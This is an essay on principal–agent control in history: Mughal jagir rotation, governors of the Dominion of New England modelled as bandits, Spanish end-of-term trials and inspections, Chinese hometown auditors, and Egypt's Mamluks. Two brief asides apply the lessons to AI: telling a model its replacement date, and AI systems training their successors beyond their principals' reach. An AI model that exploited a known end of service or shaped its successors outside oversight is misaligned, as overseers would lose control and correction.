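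The finance ministry moved jagirs often, in some cases every two or three years. It also scattered them, so a great noble might hold two dozen across several provinces, with no single jagir amounting to a territory. But as on the Tang frontier, the men who could do the most harm were among those moved least often. Higher-ranking holders tended to get whole subdistricts and keep them for ten years or more, and the Rajputs, a group of warrior clans, could hold their homelands in Rajasthan as part of their pay.

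Mughal transfers moved a noble away from a place but, unlike the Song system, did not separate him from his soldiers. His household and troops, including a core of his own relatives, generally moved with him to the new post. This kept together units whose men knew each other, but it made the emperor depend on how well he could control the income that supported them.

François Bernier, a French physician who lived in India in the 1660s, thought the system ruined the countryside. In his account, the holders saw no reason to spend time or money on land they might lose at any moment, so they took as much as they could from the peasants while they held it. Irfan Habib, a historian of Mughal agriculture, later made this pressure central to his explanation of the empire's fall.

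Richards judges the system less harshly. Local news writers sent reports to the provincial capital almost daily, and peasants could petition against a holder who took too much. He calls these checks imperfect but thinks they stopped the worst abuses. They also covered the holder's whole tenure, including the last months, when trouble would be most likely if Bernier is right.

Historians disagree about how often the transfers happened. Rezavi, in *Medieval State during the 17th Century*, surveys the dispute and sides with those, including Habib, who see the empire as highly centralized. Chetan Singh, who studied Punjab, in the northwest, argues instead that jagirs changed hands less often than they appear to have, and that governors there often came from the region and had local ties.

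Some of Singh's own evidence shows rapid turnover, although it concerns offices, not jagirs. *Centre and Periphery in the Mughal State* (Singh 1988) counts 22 known military intendants at Kangra, in the Punjab hills, between 1612 and 1671. They served an average of 2.7 years each, or less if the records miss anyone. But the intendant appointed in 1640–41 was the son of the governor of Lahore, his superior, and the one serving in 1644–45 was a later governor's nephew. Both seem to have left office at about the same time as their relatives. The emperor moved people often but still let relatives hold neighboring posts, and his transfers broke up these family groups only because he removed the senior man too.

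A count of transfers can show that holders had a motive to squeeze the peasants, but not whether they did. The best test would be to compare what they collected in their last year with what they had collected before.

The transfers slowed as the empire weakened. Singh summarizes Muzaffar Alam's work on Punjab and Awadh, a province to its southeast, between 1707 and 1748. Long-term jagirs appeared, and holders sought permanent ones so that they could build a base in the region. People with charitable land grants tried to convert them into stronger local rights while keeping their old privileges. If Bernier was right, the peasants should have gained from holders who expected to stay. Whether or not they did, the emperor was worse off, because a holder with a permanent income in one region needed him less.

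### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson explained the benefit of long tenure with a story about bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can from a village, because whatever he leaves behind will go to someone else. A stationary bandit, even if he doesn't care about the villagers, keeps other bandits out and takes a moderate amount every year, because he will also collect next year's share. Olson thought many kings were bandits who had settled down.

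Many rulers have stayed in power for decades and robbed their subjects throughout. Some wanted power more than money, and others seized property to crush rivals before they could attempt a coup. *Property Rights Under Administrator-Dictators* (Goldberg and Milchtaich, 2013) therefore tests Olson's idea on appointed governors. A governor does not choose how much power he has, and his sovereign's army protects him from revolt, so his reasons for taking property should be simpler.

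Their case is the Dominion of New England, which King James II of England created by uniting Massachusetts with neighboring colonies. He gave it no elected assembly. A president or governor ruled with a council that made the laws, ran the government and heard appeals. Two men led it between 1686 and 1689 under almost the same rules, but they treated landowners in opposite ways.

### Dudley and Andros

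Joseph Dudley took office as president in May 1686. He came from Massachusetts, where his father had been governor four times, and he claimed at least 8,731 acres of land. He was commissioned to serve only until a permanent governor arrived.

Within weeks, a financier named John Blackwell was promoting a land bank. The colony had very little coin, so farmers struggled to buy seed, tools and fencing. Under Blackwell's scheme, farmers would mortgage land to the bank and receive loans in notes that it printed. In September the council approved the scheme and made the notes legal tender for all debts and taxes, a privilege that the Bank of England's founders failed to obtain eight years later. Dudley, his deputy and another council member were three of the bank's four directors.

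Sir Edmund Andros, the permanent governor, arrived in December 1686. He was a soldier from Guernsey who had already governed New York, and he owned no land in Massachusetts. In May 1687 he began telling landowners that their titles were invalid. He argued, among other things, that the land had returned to the Crown when Massachusetts lost its charter and that Native Americans had had no right to sell it. Owners had to petition him for a survey and a new title. Colonists complained of fees above £50 for plots worth less than £200. The fees went to Andros and his friends, as custom then allowed, and he also granted his friends some of the confiscated land.

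The bank's partners apparently tried to buy Andros off. They added 12 shares to the original 100 for an important person whom they could not yet name, and Goldberg thinks this was probably Andros (*Bankers, Bandits, and a Folk Theorem*). He did not join. Shares in a Massachusetts bank would have been worth little to a man living in England or another colony, especially as the bank intended to pay in its own notes.

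In July 1688 Andros received a new commission that enlarged his territory and contained no criticism of his land policy. A week later he began prosecuting members of the colony's elite for occupying the king's land. Four days after that, Blackwell announced that the bank's partners were withdrawing and the scheme was over. The colonists arrested Andros in April 1689, after hearing of the revolution against James II.

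Goldberg and Milchtaich argue that the two men's incentives should be judged by how long each expected to remain powerful in Massachusetts, rather than by the length of his appointment. Judged by appointment alone, they seem to contradict Olson, since Dudley had a few months in office and supported investment, while Andros could expect several years and wrecked it. But Dudley expected to remain a leading man in Massachusetts for the rest of his life, whatever his title, and to pass his position on to his children. Andros expected to be gone within about six years.

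### A deadline and a constant chance of removal

In the model, a ruler and a landowner deal with each other year after year. Each year the ruler either offers the owner a loan or confiscates his land. If offered a loan, the owner decides whether to accept it and invest. Investing costs him something now and produces a crop the following year, and the ruler profits from the loan. Confiscation gives the ruler the land and any crop growing on it, but he can do it only once, and it ends the relationship.

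These numbers are invented but satisfy the model's conditions. The land is worth 60. Investing costs the owner 8 and yields a crop worth 12 in today's money. The ruler earns 25 from each year's loan and values income next year at 95% of the same income now.

Suppose that everyone knows the governor will leave after exactly five years. The reasoning starts at the end and works backward:

1. In the fifth year he can earn 25 from a loan or take land worth 60. He has no later income to protect, so he takes the land.
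2. In the fourth year the owner foresees this. If he invests 8, the governor will take the crop, so he refuses the loan. The governor can take the land now for 60 or wait a year for something worth 57 to him today. He takes it now.
3. In the third year the owner foresees confiscation in the fourth, and both men reason in the same way. The argument then repeats for the second year and the first.

The governor therefore confiscates immediately and gets 60. The result would be the same with a twenty-year term, because the argument applies whenever both men know in advance which year is the last.

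Letting the king recall the governor early doesn't help either, as long as the five-year limit remains, because no single chance of the governor staying into the fifth year satisfies both him and the owner. In the fourth year, the owner will invest only if that chance is at most one in three, since otherwise he expects to lose too much of his crop. The governor will wait only if it is at least 51%, since otherwise he would probably miss his opportunity to take the land.

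Now remove the limit and suppose that the governor has a 25% chance of losing his post at the end of every year, however long he has served. He can expect to serve four years, one fewer than before. But there is no last year from which to start the reasoning, and his prospects look the same every morning. He does better by leaving the land alone if

$$L + F \le \frac{r}{1 - p\delta}.$$

The left side is what he gains by confiscating after the owner has invested, which is the land ($L$ = 60) plus the crop ($F$ = 12), or 72. The right side is the value of all the loan profits he can expect, about 87, where $r$ is the yearly profit of 25, $p$ is the 0.75 chance of serving another year and $\delta$ is the 0.95 weight he puts on next year's income. Lending is worth more to him than confiscating, so he keeps lending and the owner keeps investing.

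| The governor's prospects | Expected years in office | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves after exactly 5 years | 5 | Confiscates in the first year |
| Leaves after exactly 20 years | 20 | Confiscates in the first year |
| 25% chance of removal every year | 4 | Can gain by leaving the land alone |
| 50% chance of removal every year | 2 | Confiscates in the first year |

The last row shows a limit of the theory. Goldberg and Milchtaich write in their introduction that a constant chance of removal can support restraint whether the expected stay is long or short. But their inequality holds only if the governor is patient enough and likely enough to stay. With these numbers, he must expect to serve at least 3.2 years. Even then, restraint is only one possible outcome. If the owner expects confiscation and refuses every loan, the governor earns nothing by waiting and confiscates at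 once.

Mughal transfers were more like a constant chance of removal than a fixed deadline. A holder could be transferred from his jagir because someone elsewhere had died or been promoted, so he could not know the date in advance. Bernier described the holders' fears in the same way. If they did squeeze the peasants, the frequency of transfers was a likelier cause than a known end date, and the remedy would have been to make transfers rarer without announcing their dates. The same distinction may matter to a company deciding whether to tell an AI model when it will be replaced.

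The model leaves out much that a real governor would have considered. It assumes that he cares only about his own income, that nobody punishes him after he leaves, and that there is no king to complain to. The relationship ends when he leaves, so the owner never has to worry about what the next governor will do. The model also assumes that both men know the limit on the term and reason perfectly from it, and the backward argument depends on that knowledge.

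### How well Andros fits

Andros probably did not face a firm limit. Goldberg and Milchtaich list the terms of governors whom the Crown appointed to American and Caribbean colonies between 1660 and 1686. Those who had left office served 5.2 years on average, and only 15% of all the governors stayed for more than six. Among the 18 who had left, between about 7% and 22% of those still serving departed in each of the first five years. Four of the remaining seven then left after six years. This supports the claim that a governor's position became much weaker around the sixth year, but the evidence is only seven men, two of whom stayed for 14 and 17 years. Strict reasoning backward from a final year would fail if a governor always had even a small chance of staying longer.

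The timing also needs explaining, because the model predicts immediate confiscation and Andros waited more than a year and a half before he prosecuted anyone. Goldberg and Milchtaich say that he was waiting to learn the king's opinion, because he had already lost his post in New York over merchants' complaints. That is believable, but it means that the king, whom the model leaves out, restrained him for most of his time in office.

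Dudley had another reason to protect land titles, since he held many himself, so we cannot separate the effect of his landholdings from the effect of his long future in Massachusetts. He did not show the same restraint with other rights. As chief justice under Andros, he refused prisoners a hearing on whether their detention was lawful and punished colonists who would not pay taxes that no assembly had approved.

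Dudley's local ties made him a better steward of the land, but they also gave a distant king reason to fear him. He had property, relatives and business partners in the colony, and he used public office to favor a bank that he helped direct. He or his former deputy governed Massachusetts in 19 of the 26 years after the revolution. Goldberg and Milchtaich note that premodern rulers rotated governors mainly to prevent such local loyalties, and that no royal governor in English America ever declared his colony independent. They think rotation also slowed growth and made subjects trust the Crown less. After Lord Cornbury stole from the treasury of New York, for instance, colonists there distrusted their governors for half a century.

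Andros's other posts suggest that his prospects were only part of the explanation. He was also an outsider in New York in the 1670s, and his critics accused him of profiting illegally from the beaver trade. But he left most land titles there alone because earlier governors had confirmed them. In 1692 he became governor of Virginia, where he faced an elected assembly and titles that royal governors had been granting since 1624. He found the land records in terrible condition and had clerks copy them without changing anyone's rights. London recalled him after six years.

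## The Spanish empire: inspections and end-of-term trials

Goldberg and Milchtaich's model of colonial governors leaves out punishment after office and complaints to the king. Spain provided for both in its American colonies from the sixteenth century. When an official's term ended, he faced a residencia, a public trial of his conduct. The king could also order a visita, an inspection usually held while the officials were still in office.

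### How the two procedures worked

Burkholder's encyclopedia entry *Residencia* describes the steps of the trial. The authorities first appointed a judge. For a corregidor, who ran a district, this was often his successor; for other officials, it was often a member of the audiencia, the high court of a colonial region. The judge posted a notice of where and when anyone the official had harmed could bring accusations. He gathered evidence, heard the defense, wrote a report and passed sentence. He then sent the papers to the audiencia or, for senior officials, to the Council of the Indies, which oversaw the American colonies from Spain. Penalties included fines, loss of property, prison and a ban on further royal service. Officials commonly appealed, and few suffered the full original punishment.

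An end-of-term trial does little to restrain an official who holds office for life. As Jiménez Jiménez points out in *Una herramienta inútil* (2015), a judge who spent his whole life in one high court could face a residencia only after his death, when the penalties fell on his heirs. In a visita, or inspection, he could be investigated while still in office.

Angeli (2013), in *¿Buenos e rectos jueces?*, describes how a visita, or inspection, of a high court worked. The king and the Council chose an inspector with no ties to the court. No statute regulated what he did, and he had no deadline. Witnesses testified in secret because the judges stayed in their posts and could take revenge. The inspector could sit in on the judges' private deliberations and read their record of votes. He asked whether they arrived on time, accepted gifts, protected Indigenous communities and played cards, and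 how they behaved with local women. He then drew up charges, collected the replies and sent everything to the Council, which alone could pass sentence. The accused could protest directly to the court in Spain during the inquiry.

Secrecy protected dishonest witnesses as well as honest ones. Many witnesses lied, some because the judges had paid them, so inspectors checked testimony against the court's own books.

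### Seventy-two charges in Lima

The high court in Lima dated from 1542, and by 1560 it had twice governed Peru by itself. About 480 of the colony's roughly 8,000 Spaniards held encomiendas, grants that entitled them to tribute or labor from Indigenous communities, and the judges or their children had formed close ties with the holders' families. King Philip II, who was bankrupt, sent three commissioners to report on whether he could sell the encomiendas permanently. He also assigned one of them, Diego Briviesca de Muñatones, to inspect the court.

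Briviesca reached Lima in October 1560, and in April 1561 he presented 72 charges against four judges. The first was that they had split into factions. Angeli explains that this charge came first because the judges kept the reasons for their judgments secret, so people would trust a judgment only if the court seemed united and impartial.

Several charges described judges building a power base. The judges had given friends vacant encomiendas that belonged to the king, appointed relatives to district posts, heard relatives' cases and concealed royal orders. Other charges concerned neglect. The judges had set the tribute of Indigenous communities without inspecting them, and had left Peru without a working high court when they went to fight the rebel Francisco Hernández Girón. They also kept 50 holidays a year in addition to the city's own.

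A lawyer for three of the judges replied that any hostile witnesses were people who had lost cases. He said the holidays were as old as the court, and that the judges had missed prison inspections because the viceroy, the king's representative in Peru, had moved the prisoners to the city jail. He also said the judges had gone to war because the army kept losing without them, and that the rebel's defeat had proved them right.

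Some of these answers are reasonable, and it is hard to tell from the list which charges the king should have cared about most. Burkholder partly blames the law, because the Crown issued so many conflicting rules for the Americas that every official broke some of them. An inspector could therefore find something against anyone, and a long list of charges was weak evidence that a man was worse than his colleagues.

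Historians have found only one of the Council's sentences, the one against Diego González de Altamirano. Angeli inferred the other outcomes from the men's later careers. The table includes two men Briviesca inspected who were not among the four judges in the surviving charges.

| Official | What happened to him |
|---|---|
| Diego González de Altamirano | Received a ten-year suspension over punishments he had imposed on several men; the Council lifted what remained of it in 1572 |
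| Melchor Bravo de Saravia | Became president of the high court in Concepción, Chile, in 1567 |
| Santillán | Became president of the high court in Quito, and later a bishop |
| Pedro Mercado de Peñalosa | Went to Spain without facing a residencia, then returned to Peru to run his businesses |
| Gregorio González de Cuenca | Served a three-month suspension; a later residencia cost him four years out of office, after which he became president of the high court in Santo Domingo |
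| Juan Bautista Monzón | Rose from prosecutor to judge in 1570 |

Connections in Spain evidently helped. Mercado had a relative on the Council of Castile, and Santillán went home to defend himself and used his contacts at court. The inspector had come from outside the judges' circle in Lima, but friends and family could still influence the men who decided the judges' future.

Angeli doubts that punishment was the main purpose. He compares the visita to a ritual in which everyone knew his part, and argues that the Crown deliberately tolerated a good deal of misconduct to keep the peace. Juan de Palafox, who inspected the high court in Mexico, wrote in 1644 that the aim was no longer perfect conduct but moderate excess. Still, the promotions sent Bravo to Chile and Santillán to Quito, away from the families and clients they had favored in Lima, as a ruler worried about entrenchment would have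 wanted.

### Bargains and patronage

By the late seventeenth century, according to Jiménez Jiménez, the residencia was failing at every level of government in Peru. One cause was that successors served as judges. People hesitated to accuse the old corregidor in front of the new one, whose favor they would need for years. The new corregidor often meant to make money in the same ways and did not want to set a standard that his own successor could apply to him.

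The two men therefore often agreed on a payment in return for a mild verdict. In 1621 a royal prosecutor named Enríquez compared the arrangement to sending a disciple to settle accounts with his master. He thought an outside judge would be no better, because that judge would bargain too. The price rose with the number of offenses, so the trial worked something like a tax on misconduct.

The judge in a viceroy's residencia, the trial at the end of his term, usually came from the high court in Lima. The viceroy went home after his term while the court's judges stayed, so he had good reason to overlook their misconduct in the hope of an easy trial. The residencia therefore weakened his supervision of the court. The judge and the accused often belonged to the same patronage network, and some were related.

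In other cases, no trial took place. In the district of Cuzco, 55 residencias of corregidores were pending in 1698, and nobody had opened proceedings there since at least 1681.

The government in Spain knew about much of this. In *Controlar sin reformar*, Andújar Castillo (2019) finds that it left the procedure for viceroys unchanged throughout the seventeenth century, despite repeated reports of the fortunes they were making. In 1712 the Prince of Santo Buono, who hoped to become a viceroy, sent one of the king's secretaries a long list of the illegal ways viceroys enriched themselves. He wanted to negotiate a fixed amount of private profit before he took the job. Andújar Castillo thinks the residencia served to limit the worst excesses and, where possible, to recover a small part of the profits through fines. He also warns against calling a viceroy honest merely because his residencia cleared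 him.

### An inspection that lasted 32 years

A visita should have avoided the problem of the friendly successor, since the inspector came from outside. *Una inspección sin resultados* (Jiménez Jiménez, 2020) follows one that began in Lima in 1664 and was still going in 1696. An anonymous complaint had persuaded the Council to send two inspectors. Juan Cornejo was to examine the high court and several other bodies, and Francisco Antonio Manzolo the treasury and the tribunal that audited it.

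Manzolo's salary of 6,000 pesos a year came out of the debts he uncovered. This encouraged him to look for money, but it also gave him a reason never to finish. Although the rules barred both inspectors from forming family ties in the area, he married the daughter of a former accountant of the audit tribunal. He later became an accountant at the tribunal.

Cornejo became the viceroy's favorite and gave a member of his household a job on the inspection. One official complained that Cornejo's son was serving as an infantry captain at age twelve. The judges of the high court accused Cornejo of taking 50,000 pesos, with another 10,000 to follow, in connection with a mine owner's purchase of a district post. He had come to inspect these judges, so their accusation alone does not prove his guilt. The Council ordered him home in March 1666, but the order took six months to reach Lima, and until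 then he carried on almost without restraint.

An inspector is a delegated agent too, and these two had several elements of a power base. They controlled what the Council heard, could threaten people with charges and had jobs to hand out. They became more like the officials they were inspecting the longer they stayed.

The Council next tried local men, who cost less. In 1670 it chose Álvaro de Ybarra, a judge in the high court he was to inspect. After Ybarra died in 1675, the viceroy recommended another judge and an accountant of the audit tribunal who had bought his post. The viceroy admitted that every judge in Lima might have a wife, relatives or friends with ties to the treasury. When that judge died too, the Council appointed Juan de Peñalosa, a prosecutor who tried to avoid the job because he feared his colleagues' resentment. In 1685 a later viceroy advised the Council to expect no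 results on the treasury, because Peñalosa and the accountant could not agree.

The inspection did bring in some money. In 1696 Peñalosa, answering an accusation of illegal property dealing, said his work had earned the treasury more than 470,000 pesos from Lima's merchant guild and 148,000 pesos in uncollected taxes. He had good reason to exaggerate. Even if his figures are right, the inspection left the institutions in much the same state as when it began, according to Jiménez Jiménez.

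Long inspections were a recurring problem. Angeli describes one in Charcas, in what is now Bolivia, that began in 1633 and went through two inspectors. The third inspector wrote to the king that he would gladly leave the job, even under arrest, but the king made him stay for several more years.

A faster inspection was possible. *Las visitas generales a la Audiencia de Quito en el siglo XVII* (Ponce Leiva, 2023) compares two visitas of the high court in Quito. The first began in 1624 and took 13 years. Its first inspector, a member of the Inquisition, caused so much conflict that the Council dismissed him, and his replacement took years to present the final charges. In the second visita, the inspector Mateo Mata Ponce de León sent off his complete file in 1692, about 20 months after he arrived, and the sentences followed in 1696.

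The Council had told Mata to be quick and refused his request for more time. It had also asked him to cover only the previous ten years, while the first inspection went back 34. These limits probably helped, but Mata was also lucky that the president of the court, who would have been his main opponent, had died before he arrived. Mata also had a personal interest in finishing, because he was taking over as president. This gave him authority over the court but made him another successor investigating his predecessor.

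### The sale of offices

While these inspections dragged on, the Crown began to sell many of the posts it was trying to supervise. In the introduction to a book on the practice, Guardado (2025) dates the start of the systematic sale of high offices to 1670, when Spain needed money for its wars. By the time the sales ended in 1751, the Crown had sold more than 2,600 posts. Most were district governorships, but they also included seats on the high courts, whose members judged many residencias.

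A district post sold for about 4,000 pesos on average, which an Indigenous laborer would have had to work every day for 44 years to earn. Historians estimate that such a post could bring its holder 60,000 to 150,000 pesos. If those profits had been typical, buyers would presumably have bid the price much higher, so the estimates may describe the best posts. Even so, a buyer expected to recover the price, and he knew which places offered the most. Someone with merchant connections, for example, could bid for a port and profit from smuggling.

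Selling a post need not lead to bad government. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that a buyer would take better care of an office as long as he received a salary and not fees. But in Spanish America, officials had large opportunities for private profit. Guardado also finds that buyers had lower social status and weaker career ties to the Crown than appointed officials, so they had less to lose by displeasing the king. Revolts were more common where the Crown had sold offices more intensively. Since buyers were drawn to places with more to extract, the sales may not explain the whole difference.

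By selling offices, the Crown also made its own agents harder to remove. Dismissing a buyer meant refunding his money, and a king who sold offices because he was short of cash was reluctant to do that, even when he knew of serious misconduct. Andújar Castillo notes that people at the time did not regard office sales or patronage as corruption, so an honest inspector might have seen nothing in them to report.

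### What inspections still achieved

Jiménez Jiménez calls the residencia useless in his title, but he thinks it made officials somewhat more careful. It marked a rough line between corruption that people tolerated and corruption they did not. The Duke of la Palata, viceroy of Peru in the 1680s, revived an earlier proposal to abolish the trial for viceroys, arguing that lying witnesses could damage the dignity of the king's representative. His effort suggests that the trial was more than a formality.

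Ponce Leiva makes a stronger case for the visita as a source of information. Letters from private individuals set off most of the inspections in the Americas, and many inspectors paid close attention to their allegations. She concludes that the most effective control was subjects' right to write directly to the king. These letters bypassed the official and his friends in the high court, and they cost the Crown almost nothing. But nobody knows how many the Council ignored.

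Researchers also cannot count the offenses that officials decided not to commit. The Spanish records contain accusations and sentences, and a short list of charges could mean that the official was honest, a witness was frightened or the judge was friendly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a way to compare different inspectors examining the same place.

### Auditors in their hometowns

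Modern China offers such a comparison. Each province has a chief auditor, whose office checks city governments' finances or supervises the local auditors who do so. *Hometown Ties and the Quality of Government Monitoring* (Chu, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) uses audit results for 277 cities between 2006 and 2016 and the birthplaces of all 66 chief auditors. Chief auditors change often. When a new one takes over, his birthplace gains a hometown auditor, and his predecessor's birthplace usually loses one.

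The researchers could therefore compare a city with itself under different auditors. In simplified form, they estimated

$$\log(\text{questionable money}) = \beta \times \text{hometown auditor} + \text{city effect} + \text{year effect} + \text{other controls}.$$

"Hometown auditor" equals 1 when the chief auditor was born in the city and 0 otherwise. The city effect removes lasting differences between cities, such as in wealth or corruption. The year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. The other controls include the city's income and the auditor's age and career. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.471. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means audits found $1 - e^{-0.471}$, or 38%, less questionable money under a hometown auditor. The number of audits hardly changed, but each one found less.

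Only about 6% of the observations involved a hometown auditor. In the 339 observations from cities that had been under both kinds of auditor, the gap was about 35%.

A low figure might be good news. Perhaps a hometown auditor knows the city so well that its officials do not dare to misbehave. Chu and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- **The auditor's first year.** Officials could not easily predict who the next chief auditor would be, so much of the spending he examined at first dated from before they knew. If fear of him explained the gap, it should have been close to zero in that year. It was smaller, at about 25%, but still clearly above zero, and its difference from later years could have been chance.
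- **Audits under a higher authority.** When a mayor or city party secretary leaves, the law requires an audit under the province's Organization Department, which controls promotions. This limits the auditor's freedom to be lenient but not his use of local knowledge. The gap was about 25% in those years and 49% in others.
- **State-owned companies.** Under a hometown auditor, locally owned state companies showed more signs of adjusting their operations to improve reported profits, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Companies that feared a strict auditor should have done less of this. A second measure of manipulation showed only a weak connection.

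Together, these results make leniency the more likely explanation, but they cannot show whether the auditors took bribes or just went easy on people from home. Chu and colleagues found no such effect when the auditor came from the same province but a different city. Barring auditors from inspecting the city where they were born might therefore be enough in this setting, though Indian civil servants did worse anywhere in their home state.

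The finding supports the Spanish preference for inspectors from outside, but it concerns only ties of birth, whereas Manzolo formed his ties in Lima. The evidence from departing mayors suggests that having a stronger body supervise the inspector could partly remedy both kinds of tie. General pressure to find more corruption may not be enough. Audits found much more questionable money after China began a national anti-corruption campaign in late 2012, but the hometown gap did not clearly shrink.

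### Why a ruler might suspend supervision

Even a ruler with honest inspectors might not want to use them all the time. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Local Bureaucracy in a Centralized State*, model a ruler who wants local knowledge, hard work and honesty from a local official. Each year the ruler can govern the region directly or delegate it, with or without supervision. Supervision stops the official from stealing and lets the ruler see the results. But results depend partly on luck, so the ruler can never be sure how hard the official worked.

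The figures in the table are invented. Local knowledge is worth 4 to the ruler, and hard work another 3. An unsupervised official takes 2 from the ruler. Holding the post is worth 5 to the official, and working hard subtracts 1 from that.

| Arrangement | Ruler's gain | Official's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised official works hard | 7 | 4 |
| Supervised official does the minimum | 4 | 5 |
| Unsupervised official does the minimum and steals | 2 | 7 |
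| Ruler governs directly | 0 | 0 |

If the ruler and the official dealt with each other for only one year, the official would do the minimum, because that gives him 5 instead of 4. To make him work, the ruler has to link his future to his results. She can threaten to govern the region directly after very bad results, or promise to suspend supervision after very good ones, which lets him steal for a while as a reward.

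Either step leaves her worse off that year, with 0 or 2 instead of the 4 she could have had by supervising an official who does the minimum. Nobody can force her to keep her word, so the official will believe her only if following through is in her interest. It can be, if doing so leads back to years of hard work that are worth 7 to her.

When hard work matters enough for the ruler to offer these incentives, she at first gets everything she wants, because she delays rewards and punishments for as long as she can. But good or bad results add up, and eventually she has to do what she promised. In the long run, the relationship settles into one of three patterns. She may alternate between delegation and direct rule, sometimes losing local knowledge. She may alternate between supervision and no supervision, sometimes losing honesty. Or she may supervise permanently and accept that the official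 does the minimum.

In the model, permanent supervision is best if hard work matters little. If it matters a great deal, the relationship eventually settles into one of the two alternating patterns, depending on the official's early record. The more an unsupervised official can steal, the easier it is to sustain suspended supervision as a reward, because he will work harder to earn it. Liu and colleagues give the historical example of the English East India Company, which rewarded employees with the right to trade for themselves even though this could erode its own monopoly.

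Spain's tolerance only partly resembles the model's, which is a cheap substitute for decent salaries. In the model, an official earns his freedom through good results, and supervision later returns. The corregidores of Cuzco went at least 17 years without a trial, whether they had governed well or badly. Those who bought their posts had paid for the opportunity before they had done any work. This arrangement brought the Crown revenue but gave officials little reason to work harder.

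## Egypt's Mamluks: posts that could not be inherited

The rulers of medieval Egypt bought foreign boys from merchants, trained them as soldiers, freed them and gave some of them high command. Such a soldier was called a mamluk, Arabic for "owned". The system was supposed to produce commanders with no family to support them and no heirs to take over their posts. In 1250 a group of mamluks murdered their sultan, and the Mamluk state that followed lasted until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

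### A nobility meant to last one generation

Aqtay, one of the most powerful commanders of the early 1250s, entered his career through the slave trade. *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah* (Lev 2023) cites a chronicler's report that a man in Damascus bought him as a boy, brought him up and sold him for 1,000 dinars. Years later, when Aqtay controlled the revenues of Alexandria, he got his former owner out of a Syrian prison and brought him to the city.

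Rulers hoped that mamluks would become attached to their masters. Most early mamluks were Kipchaks, a Turkic people from the steppe north of the Black Sea, whose families the Mongol invasion had uprooted. A Kipchak boy had no relatives in Egypt, so his master and the boys who trained beside him took their place. *Mamluks and Their Relatives in the Period of the Mamluk Sultanate (1250–1517)* (Yosef 2012) describes three principles that the historian David Ayalon saw in the system. A mamluk was loyal to his master, he stood by the other mamluks of the same master, and he belonged to a "one generation nobility" whose members did not pass status, privileges or property to their sons.

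Religious law partly explains why sons were excluded. Muslims could not enslave a freeborn Muslim, so a mamluk's son could not enter the corps as his father had. Sons who wanted a military career usually joined an auxiliary corps of lower standing.

An amir, or commander, supported his household and troops from an iqta, the right to collect revenue from a stated area. Like the Mughal jagir, an iqta was payment for service, and the sultan could take it back. In 1220, during a crusader invasion, several amirs plotted against Sultan al-Kamil. He bought them off with money and larger iqtas while the war lasted. A year later, after the crusaders had left, he exiled the plotters and gave their iqtas to his own mamluks.

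The sultan could recover the post and the iqta, but not everything an amir had bought with the income. Lev describes amirs who put their surplus into commercial buildings and sugar factories. They also turned property, and even iqta land, into endowments that provided for their children. An amir could therefore leave his son wealth, but not his command. To do this he needed ever larger iqtas, so he had more reason to fight other amirs for them.

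### The takeover of 1250

Al-Kamil's son al-Salih Ayyub had trouble with mamluks before he became sultan. His family, the Ayyubids, had ruled Egypt since Saladin. In 1230, while governing the country in his father's absence, al-Salih used money from merchants and the treasury to buy 1,000 mamluks according to one chronicler, or 400 according to another. His half-brother's mother wrote to al-Kamil that al-Salih was trying to seize the country. Al-Kamil arrested several of al-Salih's men, tried to recover the money, removed him as heir and sent him to the lands east of the Euphrates. About ten years later al-Salih lost Damascus to a rival, and most of his mamluks at the time deserted him.

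Al-Salih relied on mamluks even more after he took power in Egypt in 1240. Some of the men who had invited him there were former mamluks of his uncle. They had just overthrown his half-brother, and al-Salih did not trust them. He arrested their commander and gave the group's iqtas to his own mamluks. By 1241 most of his amirs came from his own household.

Al-Salih's best-known regiment, the Bahriyya, gave him a group of officers who owed their careers to him and knew one another well. The fifteenth-century historian al-Maqrizi traced the regiment's name to its quarters on Rawda, an island in the Nile where al-Salih built extensively. But neither of the two chroniclers closest to the events connects the regiment with the island, and Lev notes that an earlier sultan already had mamluks with the same name.

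In 1249 King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt. Al-Salih died during the war, on 23 November, at al-Mansura in the Nile Delta. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had once been his slave, concealed the death. According to *Shajar al-Durr*, an article on her rule, she told only the eunuch in charge of the sultan's mamluks, because she wanted the army and the high officials to accept al-Salih's son Turan Shah before the news came out. Turan Shah was in southeastern Anatolia, so an amir from a prominent family took temporary command of the army and issued the documents that confirmed iqtas.

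On 9 February 1250 French cavalry broke into al-Mansura and killed this amir, but they scattered through the streets and the defenders destroyed them. Turan Shah arrived the next day. On the way he had stopped in Damascus, where he gave the local amirs money and robes and kept the governor in office. At al-Mansura he announced that he wanted to replace the men his father's government had depended on. On 3 May his father's mamluks murdered him.

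The mamluks did not put one of their own on the throne at once. Shajar al-Durr became ruler, and Aybak, an amir who had been al-Salih's mamluk, took command of the army. In July she had to marry Aybak, who took a royal title. A six-year-old Ayyubid prince served as nominal sultan, and for a time official documents carried both his name and Aybak's. Aybak later imprisoned the boy.

The sultan's right to take back posts strengthened al-Salih while he lived. After he died, it gave his officers a reason to fear his heir, who had no obligations to them and could take away everything they held.

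### How the corps reproduced itself

A mamluk who became ruler also became the state's leading buyer of mamluks. By 1253 Aybak had promoted his own senior mamluks to amir and made one of them, Qutuz, his viceroy. He also gave iqtas to newcomers from Syria. The Bahriyya regiment, led by Aqtay, demanded more for itself, and Aqtay married into an Ayyubid ruling family. Aybak had him killed on 1 January 1254, and most of the regiment fled to Damascus.

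Shajar al-Durr had Aybak murdered in 1257, and she died soon afterwards. The amirs recognized Aybak's young son, but Aybak's mamluks held the Citadel of Cairo and arrested the boy's regent. Qutuz deposed the boy in 1259. In September 1260 he defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut, in Palestine, and seven weeks later conspirators killed him. Their leader, Baybars, a former mamluk of al-Salih, became sultan the same day.

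Aybak had promoted the man who deposed his son, and later sultans also risked promoting men who would depose their heirs. They kept buying mamluks because they needed amirs of their own to balance those inherited from the last ruler. Former mamluks now chose the recruits, trained them and decided which to promote. No principal outside the group could change the training or stop the purchases. The same problem could arise with AI systems that help train their successors.

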